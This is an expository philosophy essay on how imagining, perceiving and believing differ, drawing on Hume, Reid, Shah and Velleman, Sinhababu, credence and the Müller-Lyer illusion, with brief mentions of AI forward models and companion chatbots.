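# Imagining, perceiving and believing: how simulated states differ from beliefs in minds and machines

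## What it is to imagine, to perceive and to believe

Imagining, perceiving and believing are ways a mind can represent a situation. To perceive something is to register it through the senses as present. To believe something, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), is to take it to be the case or regard it as true. To imagine, according to the encyclopedia's *Imagination* (2011), is "to represent without aiming at things as they actually, presently, and subjectively are". People imagine when they plan, pretend, read novels or wonder what would have happened if they had left the house earlier, and they would be in trouble if they regularly mistook what they imagined for fact. Aristotle distinguished imagination from perception and thought. Psychologists and neuroscientists now study the difference experimentally, and it also matters for artificial agents that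 plan by predicting the results of actions they have not taken.

A woman sees a cup at the edge of a table. She believes it is there, and she still believes this after she turns to the sink and can no longer see it. She pictures the cup falling. She also believes it would fall if someone pushed it.

That last state is a belief about an imagined outcome. The outcome has not happened and may never happen, but her belief about it is still false if somebody has glued the cup to the table. Her picture of the cup falling is not wrong about anything, whether or not the cup is glued, and she could just as easily have pictured it floating up to the ceiling.

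### Content, attitude and format

A state's content is what it represents, for example that the cup is at the edge of the table, or that the cup is falling. An attitude is the way a mind takes a content. The woman believes that the cup is at the edge, while a neighbour who hates the cup might want it to be there, so they have different attitudes to the same content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains the difference by how each attitude relates to the world. A belief is true if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way the person wants it.

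Imagining fits neither pattern well, since imagining a fall that never happens is neither false nor unsatisfied. One proposal is that an imagining has to match a make-believe world instead of the actual one. Langland-Hassan (2020), in *Explaining Imagination*, objects that many imaginings have no such world to match. When he imagines his office covered in tinfoil, for example, it is hard to see what he could be getting wrong.

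Format is the form in which a mind encodes a content. The woman might encode the falling cup in something like a moving picture, or in something closer to a sentence. Van Leeuwen, in *Pennywise Parsimony*, a reply to Langland-Hassan's book, says that a state containing imagery can be a belief, and credits Langland-Hassan with correcting the assumption that it cannot. The example is a judgment about how the Arc de Triomphe would look in silver paint. The judgment has a part that works like words ("the Arc de Triomphe painted silver would be ...") and a visual image that completes it, and the whole is true or false depending on whether the arch would look like that. The woman's belief that the cup would go like *this* if someone pushed it may have the same structure, with an image of the fall supplying the "this". She then holds true a claim about what would happen, without holding true what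 the image on its own represents, which is that the cup is falling.

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists identify an attitude by its functional role, meaning its typical causes and effects. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides this role into inputs, outputs and internal conditions. The inputs are mostly evidence; the woman believes that the cup is at the edge because she saw it there. The outputs are actions, which beliefs produce together with desires. She wants the cup whole, so she moves it inward. Internally, people take their beliefs as settled when they reason, and she will rely on the cup's position when she decides whether to shake out the tablecloth. Her picture of the cup falling has a different role. A worry or a whim may cause it without any evidence of a fall, and she does not fetch the dustpan. Philosophers sometimes talk of a "belief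 box", and Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich add a "possible world box" for contents a person merely entertains, but the boxes stand for differences in role and need not be places in the brain.

Being committed to a content means holding it true, so that it can guide reasoning and action about the actual world. Van Leeuwen thinks the ability to go without commitment is the central feature of imagining. He writes that a person can hold an idea in mind and play with it without committing herself to its truth or falsity, to its being possible, or to acting as though the world were that way. She may be doing this in order to decide whether to believe the idea, but she still has it for a time before she decides.

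Commitment can also be limited to what someone imagines. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) discusses users of companion chatbots such as Replika who, to enjoy the conversation more, treat it as true within their imagination that the chatbot has feelings. Such a user is committed to the claim in a limited sense, because she affirms it in her own thinking while the engagement lasts, but not in the sense given above, which concerns the actual world. Her attitude falls short of belief because she does not endorse the claim in practical inference or planning, and because she can affirm it in this way while believing the opposite.

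A simulated state represents how things would or might be, but the system is not committed to that representation. Imagining can produce one, and so can a forward model, a mechanism that predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

### Two senses of "imagine"

The word "imagine" has many uses. In *Defining imagination*, Vieten, Eitzen and colleagues (2026) drew on 180 articles to collect 60 dimensions of imagination, including dreaming and imagined speech, plus eight applied forms. Kendall Walton, whose 1990 book on make-believe shaped the modern discussion, asked what all imaginings have in common and said he did not know. In *Taking the Heterogeneity (and Unity) of Imagination Seriously*, Stein (2024) points out that this variety may mean that one concept includes many kinds, or that the word has several senses and people are talking past each other. Langland-Hassan thinks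 the word has at least two senses, just as "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, although a single mental episode can be an instance of both senses of "imagine".

In one sense, imagining is an attitude. Someone who imagines in this sense, called attitude imagining, represents that something is so without taking it to be true. In the other sense, imagining is a format of representation. It means forming mental imagery, which is perception-like representation that the matching external stimulus has not triggered. A tune running through someone's head in a silent room is mental imagery, whatever attitude she takes toward it.

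The two kinds of imagining often occur together, as when the woman pictures the cup falling and does not think that it is. But one can occur without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who reads a news alert that King's College is on fire, pictures the building in flames and believes that it is burning. She is imagining in the format sense but not in the attitude sense. Similarly, if someone in the next room asks where the cup is, the woman may answer by picturing the table, and she believes what the image represents.

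Whether attitude imagining can occur without any imagery is more contentious. Van Leeuwen's example, from an earlier paper, is a reader of *The Lord of the Rings* who imagines that elves can live forever. He says nobody could picture that, because it would take too long. Langland-Hassan adds the example of a judge whom a lawyer asks to imagine the absurd lawsuits that would follow from a bad precedent. Someone who thinks imagery is necessary can reply that the reader pictures very old-looking elves and the judge pictures people in a courtroom. Langland-Hassan concedes that such cases do not prove that imagining can occur without imagery. He thinks the balance of considerations favors his view, because if complex thought in general does not need images, it is unclear why imagining should. The definition of attitude imagining allows for images without requiring them, so it does not depend on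 who is right.

Supposing is closely related to imagining. To suppose that the cup falls is to represent its falling hypothetically, usually to reason out what follows, such as the tea spilling and the carpet staining. Langland-Hassan counts this as attitude imagining, and it fits the definition just given. Kind, in *Why We Need Imagination*, argues that supposing and imagining are distinct activities. In her view, supposing is easy and unconstrained, and someone who supposes a thing for the sake of argument stays neutral even on whether it is possible. Imagining can be hard, some people are better at it than others, and people sometimes resist it. In Tamar Szabó Gendler's example, people resist imagining that female infanticide is morally right but can suppose it for the sake of argument. These are real differences in how much a mind does with a content, but they don't affect the contrast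 with belief, because neither supposing nor imagining something commits a person to anything about the actual world.

Misperceiving is getting something wrong through the senses, as when the woman takes a shadow at the table's edge for a cup. Believing falsely is being committed to something untrue, as when she still thinks the cup is on the table after her son has put it away. In both cases she has made a mistake about the actual room, whereas someone who imagines a cup on a bare table has not. Langland-Hassan includes this difference in his definition of attitude imagining by calling it "epistemically safe", which excludes hallucinations, delusions and errors of judgment. Van Leeuwen explains that an attitude is safe if holding it towards something false does not by itself make a person mistaken. In everyday English, "imagine" can also describe a mistake, since "he imagines himself irresistible"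 usually reports a false belief.

### Same content, same format

A woman hears a crash from the next room. She forms a visual image of a cup in pieces on the floor, believes that this is what has happened, and goes for the dustpan. On another afternoon, without hearing a crash, she idly forms the same image and carries on reading. The two states have the same content and format, so something else must make the first a belief and the second a simulation.

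Much of the reasoning that follows from the two states may also be the same. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologist Alan Leslie invited children to a pretend tea party with empty cups. After seeing one cup tipped over, the children imagined that it was empty and the others were full, as they would have concluded with real tea. But children at such parties do not expect the table to be wet. Gendler calls this quarantining, meaning that what people imagine does not affect what they believe about the actual world or how they act in it.

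*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) argues that a mind or machine can calculate numerical predictions correctly whether or not it believes them. A scientist can calculate accurately from a model that she regards as false. Similarly, two procedures can work through the same hypothetical model and produce identical probabilities throughout, but one may go on to use the results in making everyday plans while the other never uses them outside the simulation.

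A similar problem arises with imagining and perceiving. *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) gives the example of someone who imagines turning a couch to find out whether it will fit through the front door. To get a reliable answer, she has to draw on what she has learned from seeing and moving real objects. A separate system for imagining would need a copy of all that knowledge, so it is more efficient for the brain to use its perceptual systems for imagining too. But activity in those systems is then no longer enough to establish whether anything is there, and she should not come to believe that she has already brought the couch inside because she imagined it in the doorway.

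Dijkstra and colleagues ask how a brain distinguishes imagining from perceiving, which is a separate question from what makes the two different. A cashier may detect a forged banknote by the feel of the paper, but it is a forgery because of who printed it. Similarly, a brain might sort its states by a cue that is usually reliable but has nothing to do with what makes a state a belief. The candidate answers below have been used to address both questions.

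- Strength: beliefs and perceptions are more vivid or forceful than imaginings, an idea that goes back to David Hume.
- Origin: the cup itself causes the perception of it, and evidence about the cup causes the belief, whereas imagining starts from within.
- Control: people can imagine what they like, and Dorsch (2005), in *Imagination and the Will*, accordingly treats imaginings as mental actions whose content depends directly on what we want them to represent.
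- Aim: belief aims at truth, in the sense that a person cannot believe something without regarding it as true, and imagining has no such aim.
- Use: a person believes what she relies on when she reasons and acts in the actual world, and merely imagines what she confines to a game, a story or a possibility she is weighing.
- Labelling: an imagined state carries some additional signal that a perceived or believed one lacks, or the other way round.

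## Believing: what makes a state a commitment to truth

The woman who hears a crash believes that the cup is in pieces. On the quiet afternoon she only pictures it in pieces, but what she has in mind is the same. Hume started from a similar case in *Of the nature of the idea or belief*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). If somebody tells him that Caesar died in his bed, he disagrees, but he understands the claim and forms all the ideas that the speaker forms. Believing something therefore cannot consist in having an extra idea that the doubter lacks. The idea of existence cannot be that extra idea, because Hume held that thinking of a cup and thinking of it as existing involve the same idea. He concluded that the difference must lie in how a person conceives the idea.

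### Livelier ideas

Hume then argued that the manner could differ in only one way. An idea can become livelier and still be an idea of the same thing, just as a shade of colour can become brighter and remain that shade, but any other change makes it an idea of something else. He concluded that a belief is a lively idea, which gets its liveliness from something the person is perceiving or remembering. In the woman's experience, crashes go with breakages, so when she hears a crash, her idea of the broken cup becomes livelier.

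This account fails because daydreams can be vivid and beliefs can be dull. Hume claimed that someone who reads a book as true history conceives its events more vividly than someone who reads it as fiction, but many readers of novels will doubt this. *Hume's Second Thoughts About Belief* compares believing that Dover is the capital of Delaware with imagining Dracula biting Lucy. The Dracula scene is surely more vivid for most people, but they believe only the claim about Dover. People also have beliefs when they have no relevant idea in mind. The woman believes that the cup is on the table even when she is asleep.

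Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, thought Hume's account absurd. He complained that it makes sensation, memory, belief and imagination "only different degrees of strength and liveliness in the idea" (quoted in Reeves 2026, *Imagery*). In *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), he argued from the case of disbelief. One man believes in life after death, another has no opinion, and a third firmly believes there is no such life. On Hume's account, the first man's idea of it should be lively and the second's faint. If the third man's idea is faint, a firm belief can go with a faint idea. If it is lively, he is in the same state as the first man, who believes the opposite. A defender of Hume could answer that the third man has a lively idea of death with nothing after it, but would then have to explain how an idea represents an absence. Reid thought that sensation, memory, belief and imagination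 differ in kind. He granted that someone with a very weak memory of an event may wonder whether she dreamed it, but held that adults of sound mind can tell remembering from merely conceiving when either is at all strong and clear.

*Hume's Second Thoughts About Belief* recounts how, within about a year, Hume used an appendix to the *Treatise* to withdraw the premise that ideas of the same thing can differ only in liveliness. He now allowed that a poem may give a livelier picture of its object than a history does, but that the reader's idea of what the history relates has a different feeling, the feeling of belief. Hume admitted that he could not describe this feeling properly. He tried "solidity", "firmness" and "steadiness", then described its effects, saying that believed ideas weigh more in thought and become "the governing principles of all our actions".

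Scholars disagree over whether Hume meant a feeling that explains these effects or a disposition to act. *Hume's Second Thoughts About Belief* argues that he meant a feeling. If that is right, his revised account still has a gap. Suppose the woman's daydream of the broken cup came with exactly that feeling but did not influence anything she inferred or did. She would have a strange moment of conviction, but there would be little reason to say she believed the cup had broken. Strength does not make a state a belief, though the brain may still use it as a cue to tell perceiving from imagining.

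### Aiming at truth

Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that beliefs aim at truth. This can't be literally true of most beliefs, because people who see a cup and believe it is there usually have no aim in doing so. *Distinguishing Belief and Imagination* (Sinhababu 2013) describes several views that instead connect belief with truth through what a person counts as success. In J. O. Urmson's example, a man who goes over a trial in his mind is remembering it if it matters whether he really conducted the defence, and imagining it if he only wants the story to be interesting or lifelike. Lloyd Humberstone held that believing something requires a background intention that the attitude should succeed only if the thing is true.

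Belief must be a commitment to truth about the actual world, because people can also care about getting a story right. Chasid (2021), in *Belief-Like Imagining and Correctness*, accepts that imaginings are judged against a make-believe world, but denies that they are literally correct or incorrect.

Shah and Velleman (2005) argue in *Doxastic Deliberation* that believing, assuming and imagining, unlike wanting, all represent the cup's fall as something that is so. Belief differs from the other two because people form it and give it up in response to evidence, whereas they keep an assumption for as long as it is useful in an argument. But Shah and Velleman think there must be more to the difference. A woman deliberating about whether to believe that the cup is broken can answer only by asking whether it is broken, a feature of belief they call transparency. Imagining is not like this, since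 learning that the cup is intact does not settle whether to imagine it broken.

Responsiveness to evidence doesn't explain transparency. Shah and Velleman point out that wishful thinking influences some beliefs, so a belief needs to respond to evidence only to some degree. If the concept of belief required nothing more, the woman could weigh other considerations alongside the evidence, such as how much happier she would be thinking the cup was whole. If a belief had to respond to evidence and nothing else, transparency would follow, but the products of wishful thinking would no longer be beliefs. They conclude that the concept of belief includes a standard of correctness, by which a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Anyone who asks whether to *believe* something is already applying this standard, so she considers only whether it is true.

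This last step is controversial. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019) argue that the most plausible version of the norm cannot explain transparency. In *There Are No Norms of Belief*, Papineau (2013) denies that belief has a special kind of norm, and thinks that what people ought to believe depends on general considerations such as moral or personal value.

Sinhababu agrees that beliefs ought to be true, but he argues that applying this norm to a state does not make it a belief, and that a state can be a belief without anyone applying the norm to it. He describes Priscilla, a pragmatist convinced that truth has no bearing on what she ought to believe. The only norm she applies to her thoughts is that they should do as much good as possible. If believing required her to apply the norm of truth, she would have no beliefs, and it is hard to accept that a philosophical opinion could leave her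 without any.

His other case is a man who decides that it is unjust to imagine that someone loves him when she does not, and so applies the norm of truth to his imaginings. One day he gets carried away and vividly imagines that a woman loves him, knowing that she doesn't. He has broken his own rule, but he has not come to believe that she loves him. In a later chapter, *Imagination and Belief*, Sinhababu adds that the man might feel guilty about the fantasy. His guilt would be puzzling if he believed that she loved him, because he would then have no reason to think he was doing anything wrong.

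A defender of the norm can reply that Priscilla may still accept the norm of truth without realising it, since she will believe bad news when the evidence is strong, even if believing it does her no good. Sinhababu answers that if the way people form beliefs reveals the norms they accept, then an ordinary person who slips into wishful thinking must accept a norm that permits it.

A better reply is that Shah and Velleman are describing what people do when they classify a state as a belief. Priscilla's neighbours can apply the standard of truth to her states even if she refuses to, and she can form a belief without using the concept of belief. Sinhababu considers this reading and objects that whether a person believed or imagined something would then often depend on other people's norms, when it should depend on evidence about that person.

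Shah and Velleman can also deal with the runaway fantasy, because they require beliefs to respond to evidence, and the fantasy doesn't. They have more trouble when the man keeps to his rule. Sinhababu imagines going back to his office after a conference, which he knows he will do. Suppose he would stop imagining it if he learned that the building had burned down. His imagining then follows the truth, and he holds it to the standard of truth, but he still has one belief and one imagining, not two beliefs. A defender could say that only the belief responds to the evidence directly, and the imagining follows the belief. This seems right, but it distinguishes the two states by their causes, without using the norm.

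Wilkinson (2014), discussing delusion, distinguishes constitutive norms from evaluative ones. Someone who breaks a constitutive norm of believing is not believing at all, while someone who breaks an evaluative norm is believing badly. Priscilla's case suggests that the norm of truth is evaluative. If she believes something false for its usefulness, she is open to criticism because she does believe it.

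### What a belief does

Sinhababu thinks that functional role is enough to distinguish the two states, and he compares them on four marks of belief that he takes from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. The first three are easy to tell apart:

- Perception: someone reading *Macbeth* sees words on a page and believes that she is reading a book. She imagines witches around a cauldron, although she sees nothing of the kind.
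- Action: people act on what they believe will get them what they want. If they acted on their daydreams in the same way, imaginative people would constantly be rearranging their lives.
- Assertion: at a party, someone asks a man whether he and his friend are dating. The question makes him imagine that they are, and he says no.

The fourth mark is inference, where belief and imagining are much more alike, as with the children who reasoned about pretend tea. But Sinhababu describes a man who imagines that his house is on fire and that he is an indestructible superhero, while believing that he is an ordinary mortal whom fire can hurt. The imagined fire and his belief about what fire can do to him together imply that he is in danger. He doesn't conclude this, either as a belief or as part of the daydream, because each kind of state mostly combines with others of its own kind.

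Inference separates the two sets of states without showing which set is the beliefs. The connections with perception and action settle that.

On a dispositional account such as Schwitzgebel's, believing something means being disposed to act, think and feel in the ways typical of someone who believes it. If the woman believes that the cup is on the table, she will reach for it there, say it is there if her son asks, and be surprised if she finds the table bare. Functionalists usually include the belief's causes as well, such as her having seen the cup. On both accounts, a person can fit only part of the pattern, and then there may be no definite answer to whether she believes it.

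Shah and Velleman describe a philosopher who has long regarded a colleague as an adversary. This might be a belief, or it might be a useful fantasy that spurs him to work harder. They think the facts can leave open which it is, and that he then has to decide whether to hold the thought to the standard of truth. Before accepting this, a functionalist would ask whether he warns his students about the colleague or refuses to sit on a committee with him. If the thought affects only how hard he works, it looks more like a fantasy.

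### Acting on a premise without believing it

A lawyer thinks her client is probably guilty, but she prepares his defence on the premise that he is innocent. She looks for other suspects, works out where he might have been that night and tells the jury that he did not do it. The premise guides her actions for months without her ever believing it.

L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman, writing separately in 1992, called this kind of attitude acceptance. Shah and Velleman use the word more broadly, for any way of representing something as so. For Cohen, accepting something means adopting a policy of using it as a premise, while believing it means being disposed to feel that it is true. People can therefore accept things by choice and for practical reasons. Bratman emphasised that acceptance can reasonably vary with context. Someone deciding whether she can afford to start a building project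 may assume the highest estimate for every cost without believing that every cost will be that high. She might drop the assumption when a friend asks what she expects to spend. Her beliefs should not change in this way from one task to the next.

So a state can guide action in one setting without being a belief. The lawyer's premise stops affecting her decisions when she leaves work, and she would not ask her client to look after her children. *Why Can't We Just Believe What We Want?* describes beliefs as having "wide cognitive scope", meaning they are available for reasoning and action generally. Quarantining keeps imaginings from having this scope. Someone who imagines being ten feet tall does not duck under a door frame, although she may conclude that she would need to if she were that tall. The conditional conclusion is a belief, and she can use it anywhere. Similarly, the lawyer may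 come to believe that if her client is innocent, his neighbour is lying, without believing that the neighbour is lying.

### Belief in the whole pattern of behaviour

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett both explained belief in terms of interpretation. Davidson considered an interpreter who starts out knowing neither what a speaker's words mean nor what she believes. The interpreter has to work out both together, and can do so only by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and consistent. Dennett held that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour others can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On views like these, what someone believes is whatever best makes sense of her behaviour as a whole.

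A single action often fits either a belief or an imagining. A child who lifts an empty cup to her lips may believe that it contains tea or may be pretending. If she then asks for a real drink, pretending better explains her behaviour as a whole. The lawyer's behaviour at home likewise makes it implausible that she believes in her client's innocence. Interpreting behaviour is less useful for working out what people imagine in private. If one person sitting quietly pictures a falling cup and another pictures a beach, they may behave in exactly the same way unless they talk about it. This is a weak objection to an account of belief, though, because neither person believes what she is picturing.

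Functional and interpretationist accounts can disagree about a very thorough pretence. Suppose a spy lives for thirty years as a baker who is loyal to the government. A functionalist would say that her loyal behaviour comes from a wish to protect her cover. An interpretationist can agree if she would act differently in some circumstances, such as when offered a safe chance to go home, because her pattern of behaviour includes what she would do in those circumstances. If she would behave loyally in every possible situation, the interpretationist has no grounds for denying that she is loyal. A functionalist might still deny it because of how her mind produces the behaviour. Such a case would be very unusual, and the lawyer and the child are more typical.

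### Why people cannot believe at will

People can easily imagine that someone is juggling pineapples in front of them. Sinhababu points out that they can't believe it just by intending to, although they could hire a juggler and then believe it in the ordinary way. Offering a reward for the belief wouldn't help either. In an example from *Why Can’t We Just Believe What We Want?*, someone could easily imagine that she was ten feet tall to earn a million dollars, but she couldn't believe it for the same reward, even for a moment.

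Shah and Velleman explain the difference by what a judgment requires. People can affirm almost anything to themselves at will, but an affirmation is a judgment only if the person is trying to get the answer right. Someone who affirms something without caring whether it is true is telling themselves a story or making a conjecture. Williams had similarly argued that someone who knew she was acquiring a thought regardless of its truth could not seriously regard it as a belief.

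*Why Can't We Just Believe What We Want?* argues that even if the concept of belief rules out believing at will, that does not explain why people cannot produce, at will, a state that affects their reasoning and actions as a belief does. The paper compares this to defining a species as a group whose members can breed with one another and not with outsiders. The definition rules out fertile offspring of pigs and dogs, but it does not explain why their sperm and eggs fail to combine.

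The paper's own explanation is psychological. Beliefs and imaginings draw on the same concepts, and nothing marks a thought as one or the other, so the mind has to infer which it is. One cue is how easily the thought comes. Thoughts that a person already believes, or can readily infer from her beliefs, tend to come easily. Thoughts that go against what she knows take more effort and leave her feeling uncertain, so the mind treats them as imaginings. Trying harder to believe something would therefore make it harder to believe. The paper extends this explanation to memory. A person can imagine having played billiards with Hume, but she can't make herself seem to remember the game.

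*Why Can't We Just Believe What We Want?* cites a 2015 experiment by Lisa Fazio and colleagues as evidence that ease affects confidence. Participants rated how interesting they found 88 statements, and later rated how confident they were in 176 statements, some of them repeated. Reading that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots tended to make people more confident that this was true, even when they could correctly name the kilt on a later test. But the participants weren't trying to believe anything at will, so the experiment supports only part of the explanation. Ease also can't be the only cue, as the paper acknowledges, because a father who has told the same fairy tale a hundred times can recall it effortlessly without believing it.

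On both explanations, people cannot believe at will because of something else about belief, either its connection with truth or the way the mind sorts its thoughts. Involuntariness is then a symptom of the difference between believing and imagining. Some imaginings are involuntary too. Amy Kind gives the example of gruesome scenes from a horror film that a person can't get out of her head, though the person does not believe those scenes are happening. Conversely, suppose a pill let the woman decide to believe that her broken cup was whole. If she then reached for the cup at breakfast and was astonished to find it in pieces, she would have believed it was whole, even though she had chosen to.

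### Degrees of belief

People can be more or less confident of something, and philosophers represent this confidence, called credence, as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the woman's credence that the cup will fall today is 0.1. She is committed to a view of the actual world on which a fall is possible but fairly unlikely. She is not committed to the content that the cup will fall, because she does not hold it true.

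Her credence that the cup will fall affects what she has reason to do. If it is 10% and losing the cup would cost her £20, her expected loss from leaving it there is 0.1 × £20, or £2, so it makes sense to move the cup if she would get up for less than £2. With a credence of 1%, the expected loss would be only 20p, and she might stay in her chair. Picturing the fall gives her no number to use in this calculation, because she can picture it equally vividly whether she thinks it almost certain or almost impossible.

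Her credences also have to be consistent with each other. If she is 10% confident that the cup will fall, she should be 90% confident that it won't, whereas she can imagine both outcomes as vividly as she likes. She should also change her credence when she gets new evidence, but she has no similar reason to change how vividly she pictures the fall. Suppose the cat climbs onto the table on half of the days when a cup falls and on a tenth of the days when none does. When she sees the cat there, her credence that the cup will fall should rise from 10% to (0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 36%.

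A credence can also be more or less accurate. One common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the credence and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A credence of 0.1 that the cup will fall scores 0.81 if it falls and 0.01 if it stays put. Her mental picture of the fall gets no score, because she did not estimate anything in forming it.

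One proposal is that believing something, in the ordinary sense, is having a credence in it above some threshold, perhaps 0.95. Lotteries are a problem for this view. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, a person's credence that any particular ticket will lose should be 0.999. On the threshold view, she then believes of each ticket that it will lose. She also believes that one of them will win, so her beliefs cannot all be true. Some philosophers respond that believing something involves treating the question as settled, which high confidence alone does not require. A ticket holder can imagine in detail how she would spend the prize and still put her chance of winning at one in a thousand.

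## Perceiving: how it differs from believing and from mental imagery

Most of the woman's beliefs about her kitchen come from looking at it. People who see a cup so regularly believe it is there that some philosophers have taken seeing to be a kind of believing. Seeing is also like picturing, and the brain uses some of the same systems for both. But seeing differs from believing because people sometimes see things in a way they know to be wrong, and it differs from picturing because people rarely reach for a cup they are only picturing.

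### What perception represents

Suppose a shadow at the table's edge looks to the woman like a cup. Her experience is inaccurate, but it would have been accurate if a cup had been there. Philosophers who say that perception represents the world mean that experiences have accuracy conditions like this one, which they call the content of the experience. Papineau's *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience* distinguishes this content from how the experience feels, and criticises the assumption that the two are necessarily connected.

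Naive realists think that seeing a cup is a relation of awareness between a person and the cup itself, not a representation of the cup. On this view, the relation cannot be inaccurate, so if the person gets the cup's size wrong, the mistake is in their judgment. The difference between seeing a cup and picturing one is also easy to explain, because only seeing has an actual cup as part of it.

Hallucinations are a problem for naive realism because a hallucinated cup can seem as present as a real one, although there is no cup for the person to be related to. *The Argument from Imagination* (2025) argues that naive realists therefore need two explanations of why things seem present, while those who think perception represents things need only one. Some naive realists reply that hallucinated things do not really seem present. But even if naive realism is right about ordinary seeing, it does not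 explain why someone hallucinating a cup may try to pick it up while someone picturing one does not, since neither is related to a cup.

### Seeing without believing

The Müller-Lyer figure consists of two lines of equal length. One has fins at its ends that fold back over the line like arrowheads, and the other has fins that splay outwards. The line with the splayed fins looks longer, and it goes on looking longer to someone who has just measured both. Philosophers use such cases to argue that seeing is not believing:

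1. If seeing the lines as unequal is believing that they are unequal, then anyone who sees them that way believes it.
2. A woman who has measured the lines still sees them as unequal.
3. She believes that they are equal, and does not also believe that they are unequal.
4. So seeing the lines as unequal is not believing that they are unequal.

The Ames room, a distorted room that looks normal from one spot, supports the same argument. In it, a woman can look nearly twice as tall as a man because he is farther away, and she still looks that tall to people who know the trick.

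David Armstrong and George Pitcher, who defended belief theories of perception in the 1960s and early 1970s, replied that perceiving usually produces a belief but sometimes produces only an inclination to believe, which the person's other beliefs suppress. The woman with the ruler is inclined to think the lines unequal, but she doesn't believe it because she has measured them. This fits someone new to the figure, but a psychologist who has shown it to students for thirty years may feel no such inclination, even though the lines still look just as unequal to her. Armstrong could say that she would believe they were unequal if she did not know better. That is surely true, but the obvious reason is that they look unequal, so the look is something more than the belief she would have formed. People also have suppressed inclinations to believe things without any matching experience, as when a man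 who scorns superstition feels that walking under a ladder will bring him bad luck.

Kathrin Glüer keeps the claim that experiences are beliefs but changes what they are beliefs about. In *Illusory looks*, she says that the contents of visual experiences are about how things look and are very rarely false. The woman believes that the lines look unequal and that they are equal, and these two beliefs are consistent. On this view, an illusion is misleading but not false, and someone makes an error when they judge that the lines really differ.

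This removes the contradiction, but the woman can shut her eyes and still believe that the lines look unequal, so having a belief with this content is not enough for seeing. Glüer can also require the belief to have a sensory character, but then that character largely accounts for the difference between perception and other beliefs. Her view also implies that if the experience of the shadow was wrong at all, it was wrong only about how things looked, not about there being a cup. Many people will find it more natural to say that their eyes deceived them.

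A bolder reply is that the woman believes both that the lines are unequal and that they are equal. Quilty-Dunn, in *Believing in Perceiving*, defends a theory, going back to Reid, that a perceptual experience combines a sensory state with a belief caused by that state. He argues that such beliefs form automatically. An animal that had to check whether a tiger was plausible before believing it was there would be slower to run, and checking every sight against everything one knows would be too large a task. If nothing checks the belief before it forms, knowing about the illusion should not prevent it. To endorse a belief is to attribute it to oneself and be willing to defend it. The woman does not endorse the belief that the lines are unequal, so it does not control what she says or does.

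The question is how much of a belief's usual role can be missing before it stops being a belief. If someone would not assert or bet that the lines are unequal, and measuring them does not remove the supposed belief that they are, it looks like a poor candidate for a belief. Quilty-Dunn answers that functional roles are dispositions, and that something can prevent them from showing themselves. A man can want to die and believe that jumping off a roof would kill him, yet not jump because other desires or fears intervene. Quilty-Dunn adds that perceptual beliefs behave normally in normal cases. Even known illusions may have some of the effects of belief, as when a tiger in virtual reality frightens someone who knows it is not there.

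He also proposes testing whether people are slower to reject a false statement when an illusion makes it look true. If they are, they may be overcoming a belief they do not know they have. But a slower answer would not prove that they have this belief, because an appearance could interfere with a judgment without being a belief. For example, people are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in green, and nobody infers that they believe the ink is red.

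Other philosophers agree that perception has a conceptual part but call it a "seeming", an attitude distinct from belief. If seeing an apple includes believing that it is an apple, that belief can combine directly with a desire for an apple and make the person reach for it. If seeing the apple includes only a seeming, the person must first form the belief. No known experiment shows which proposal is right. But even if the woman's experience of the lines contains a belief, as Quilty-Dunn holds, she relies on the belief she got from the ruler when she cuts a piece of string to match the lines.

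### Presenting things as actual

The lines look unequal to the woman even though she does not trust how they look, and this is different from wondering whether they are unequal. Mohan Matthen writes that when he looks down at his hands as he types, he has a feeling that the keyboard is really there, which he does not have when he visualises a keyboard. Richard Kimberly Heck says that perception has "assertoric force", and compares it to stating something rather than mentioning it for the sake of argument. O'Conaill (2017), in *Perceptual Presence*, quotes an older description, in which the object of perception stands before us as "bodily present".

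In *Presentational Phenomenology*, Chudnoff tries to define this feature. He imagines a blindfolded clairvoyant who walks into a room and immediately knows how the furniture is arranged. A sighted person learns the same facts, but also seems to see the furniture itself. On Chudnoff's definition, an experience presents something as so if it represents it as so and also makes the person seem to be aware of whatever makes it true. The woman's experience represents the cup as being at the edge, and she seems to see the cup there. An experience can present only some of its content. If she sees that a friend is smiling and happy, she seems to see the smile itself, while the happiness is something the smile expresses.

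Picturing a cup has a similar structure, since a person can imagine that there is a cup on the table by imagining the cup itself. But Chudnoff grants that this extends the idea only loosely, because a person can imagine an object without representing it as actual.

The difference affects what people have reason to believe. James Pryor holds that if something perceptually seems to a person to be so, that gives her some justification for believing it, though other evidence can defeat that justification. If the table looks as if it has a cup on it, that is a reason to think there is one. Picturing a cup on the table is not a reason to think there is one, although Chudnoff notes that it may be a reason to think there could be.

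So perception involves a kind of commitment that belief can overrule. Someone who has never heard of the Müller-Lyer figure looks at it and immediately takes the lines to be unequal. Someone who knows the figure has the same experience but doesn't take them to be unequal. Only the first person is fully committed, because only she will rely on the apparent difference in length. Both have an experience that leads to commitment unless something stops it, whereas idle picturing doesn't normally lead to commitment even when nothing stops it.

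It is less clear whether this force belongs to the attitude or to the content. In *Perception, force, and content*, Gregory (2024) sets out Matthen's argument that it belongs to the attitude. A belief and a hope can both have the content that the cup is whole, but only the belief presents it as true. Similarly, the argument goes, a person can visualise exactly what she sees, but only the seeing presents it as actual, so the content itself must be neutral.

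Gregory replies that perhaps nobody can visualise exactly what they see. If the woman looks at a green cup and later recalls it, her image is less vivid and usually shows less about the colour. He suggests that part of the content of seeing is the way the colour seems to be present before her. Her image could not have that content, because in any state that did, the colour would seem to be there. Other content, such as there being a cup with a handle, can occur in both. If he is right, a perception and an image can never match completely in content, so the difference between them is not purely one of attitude.

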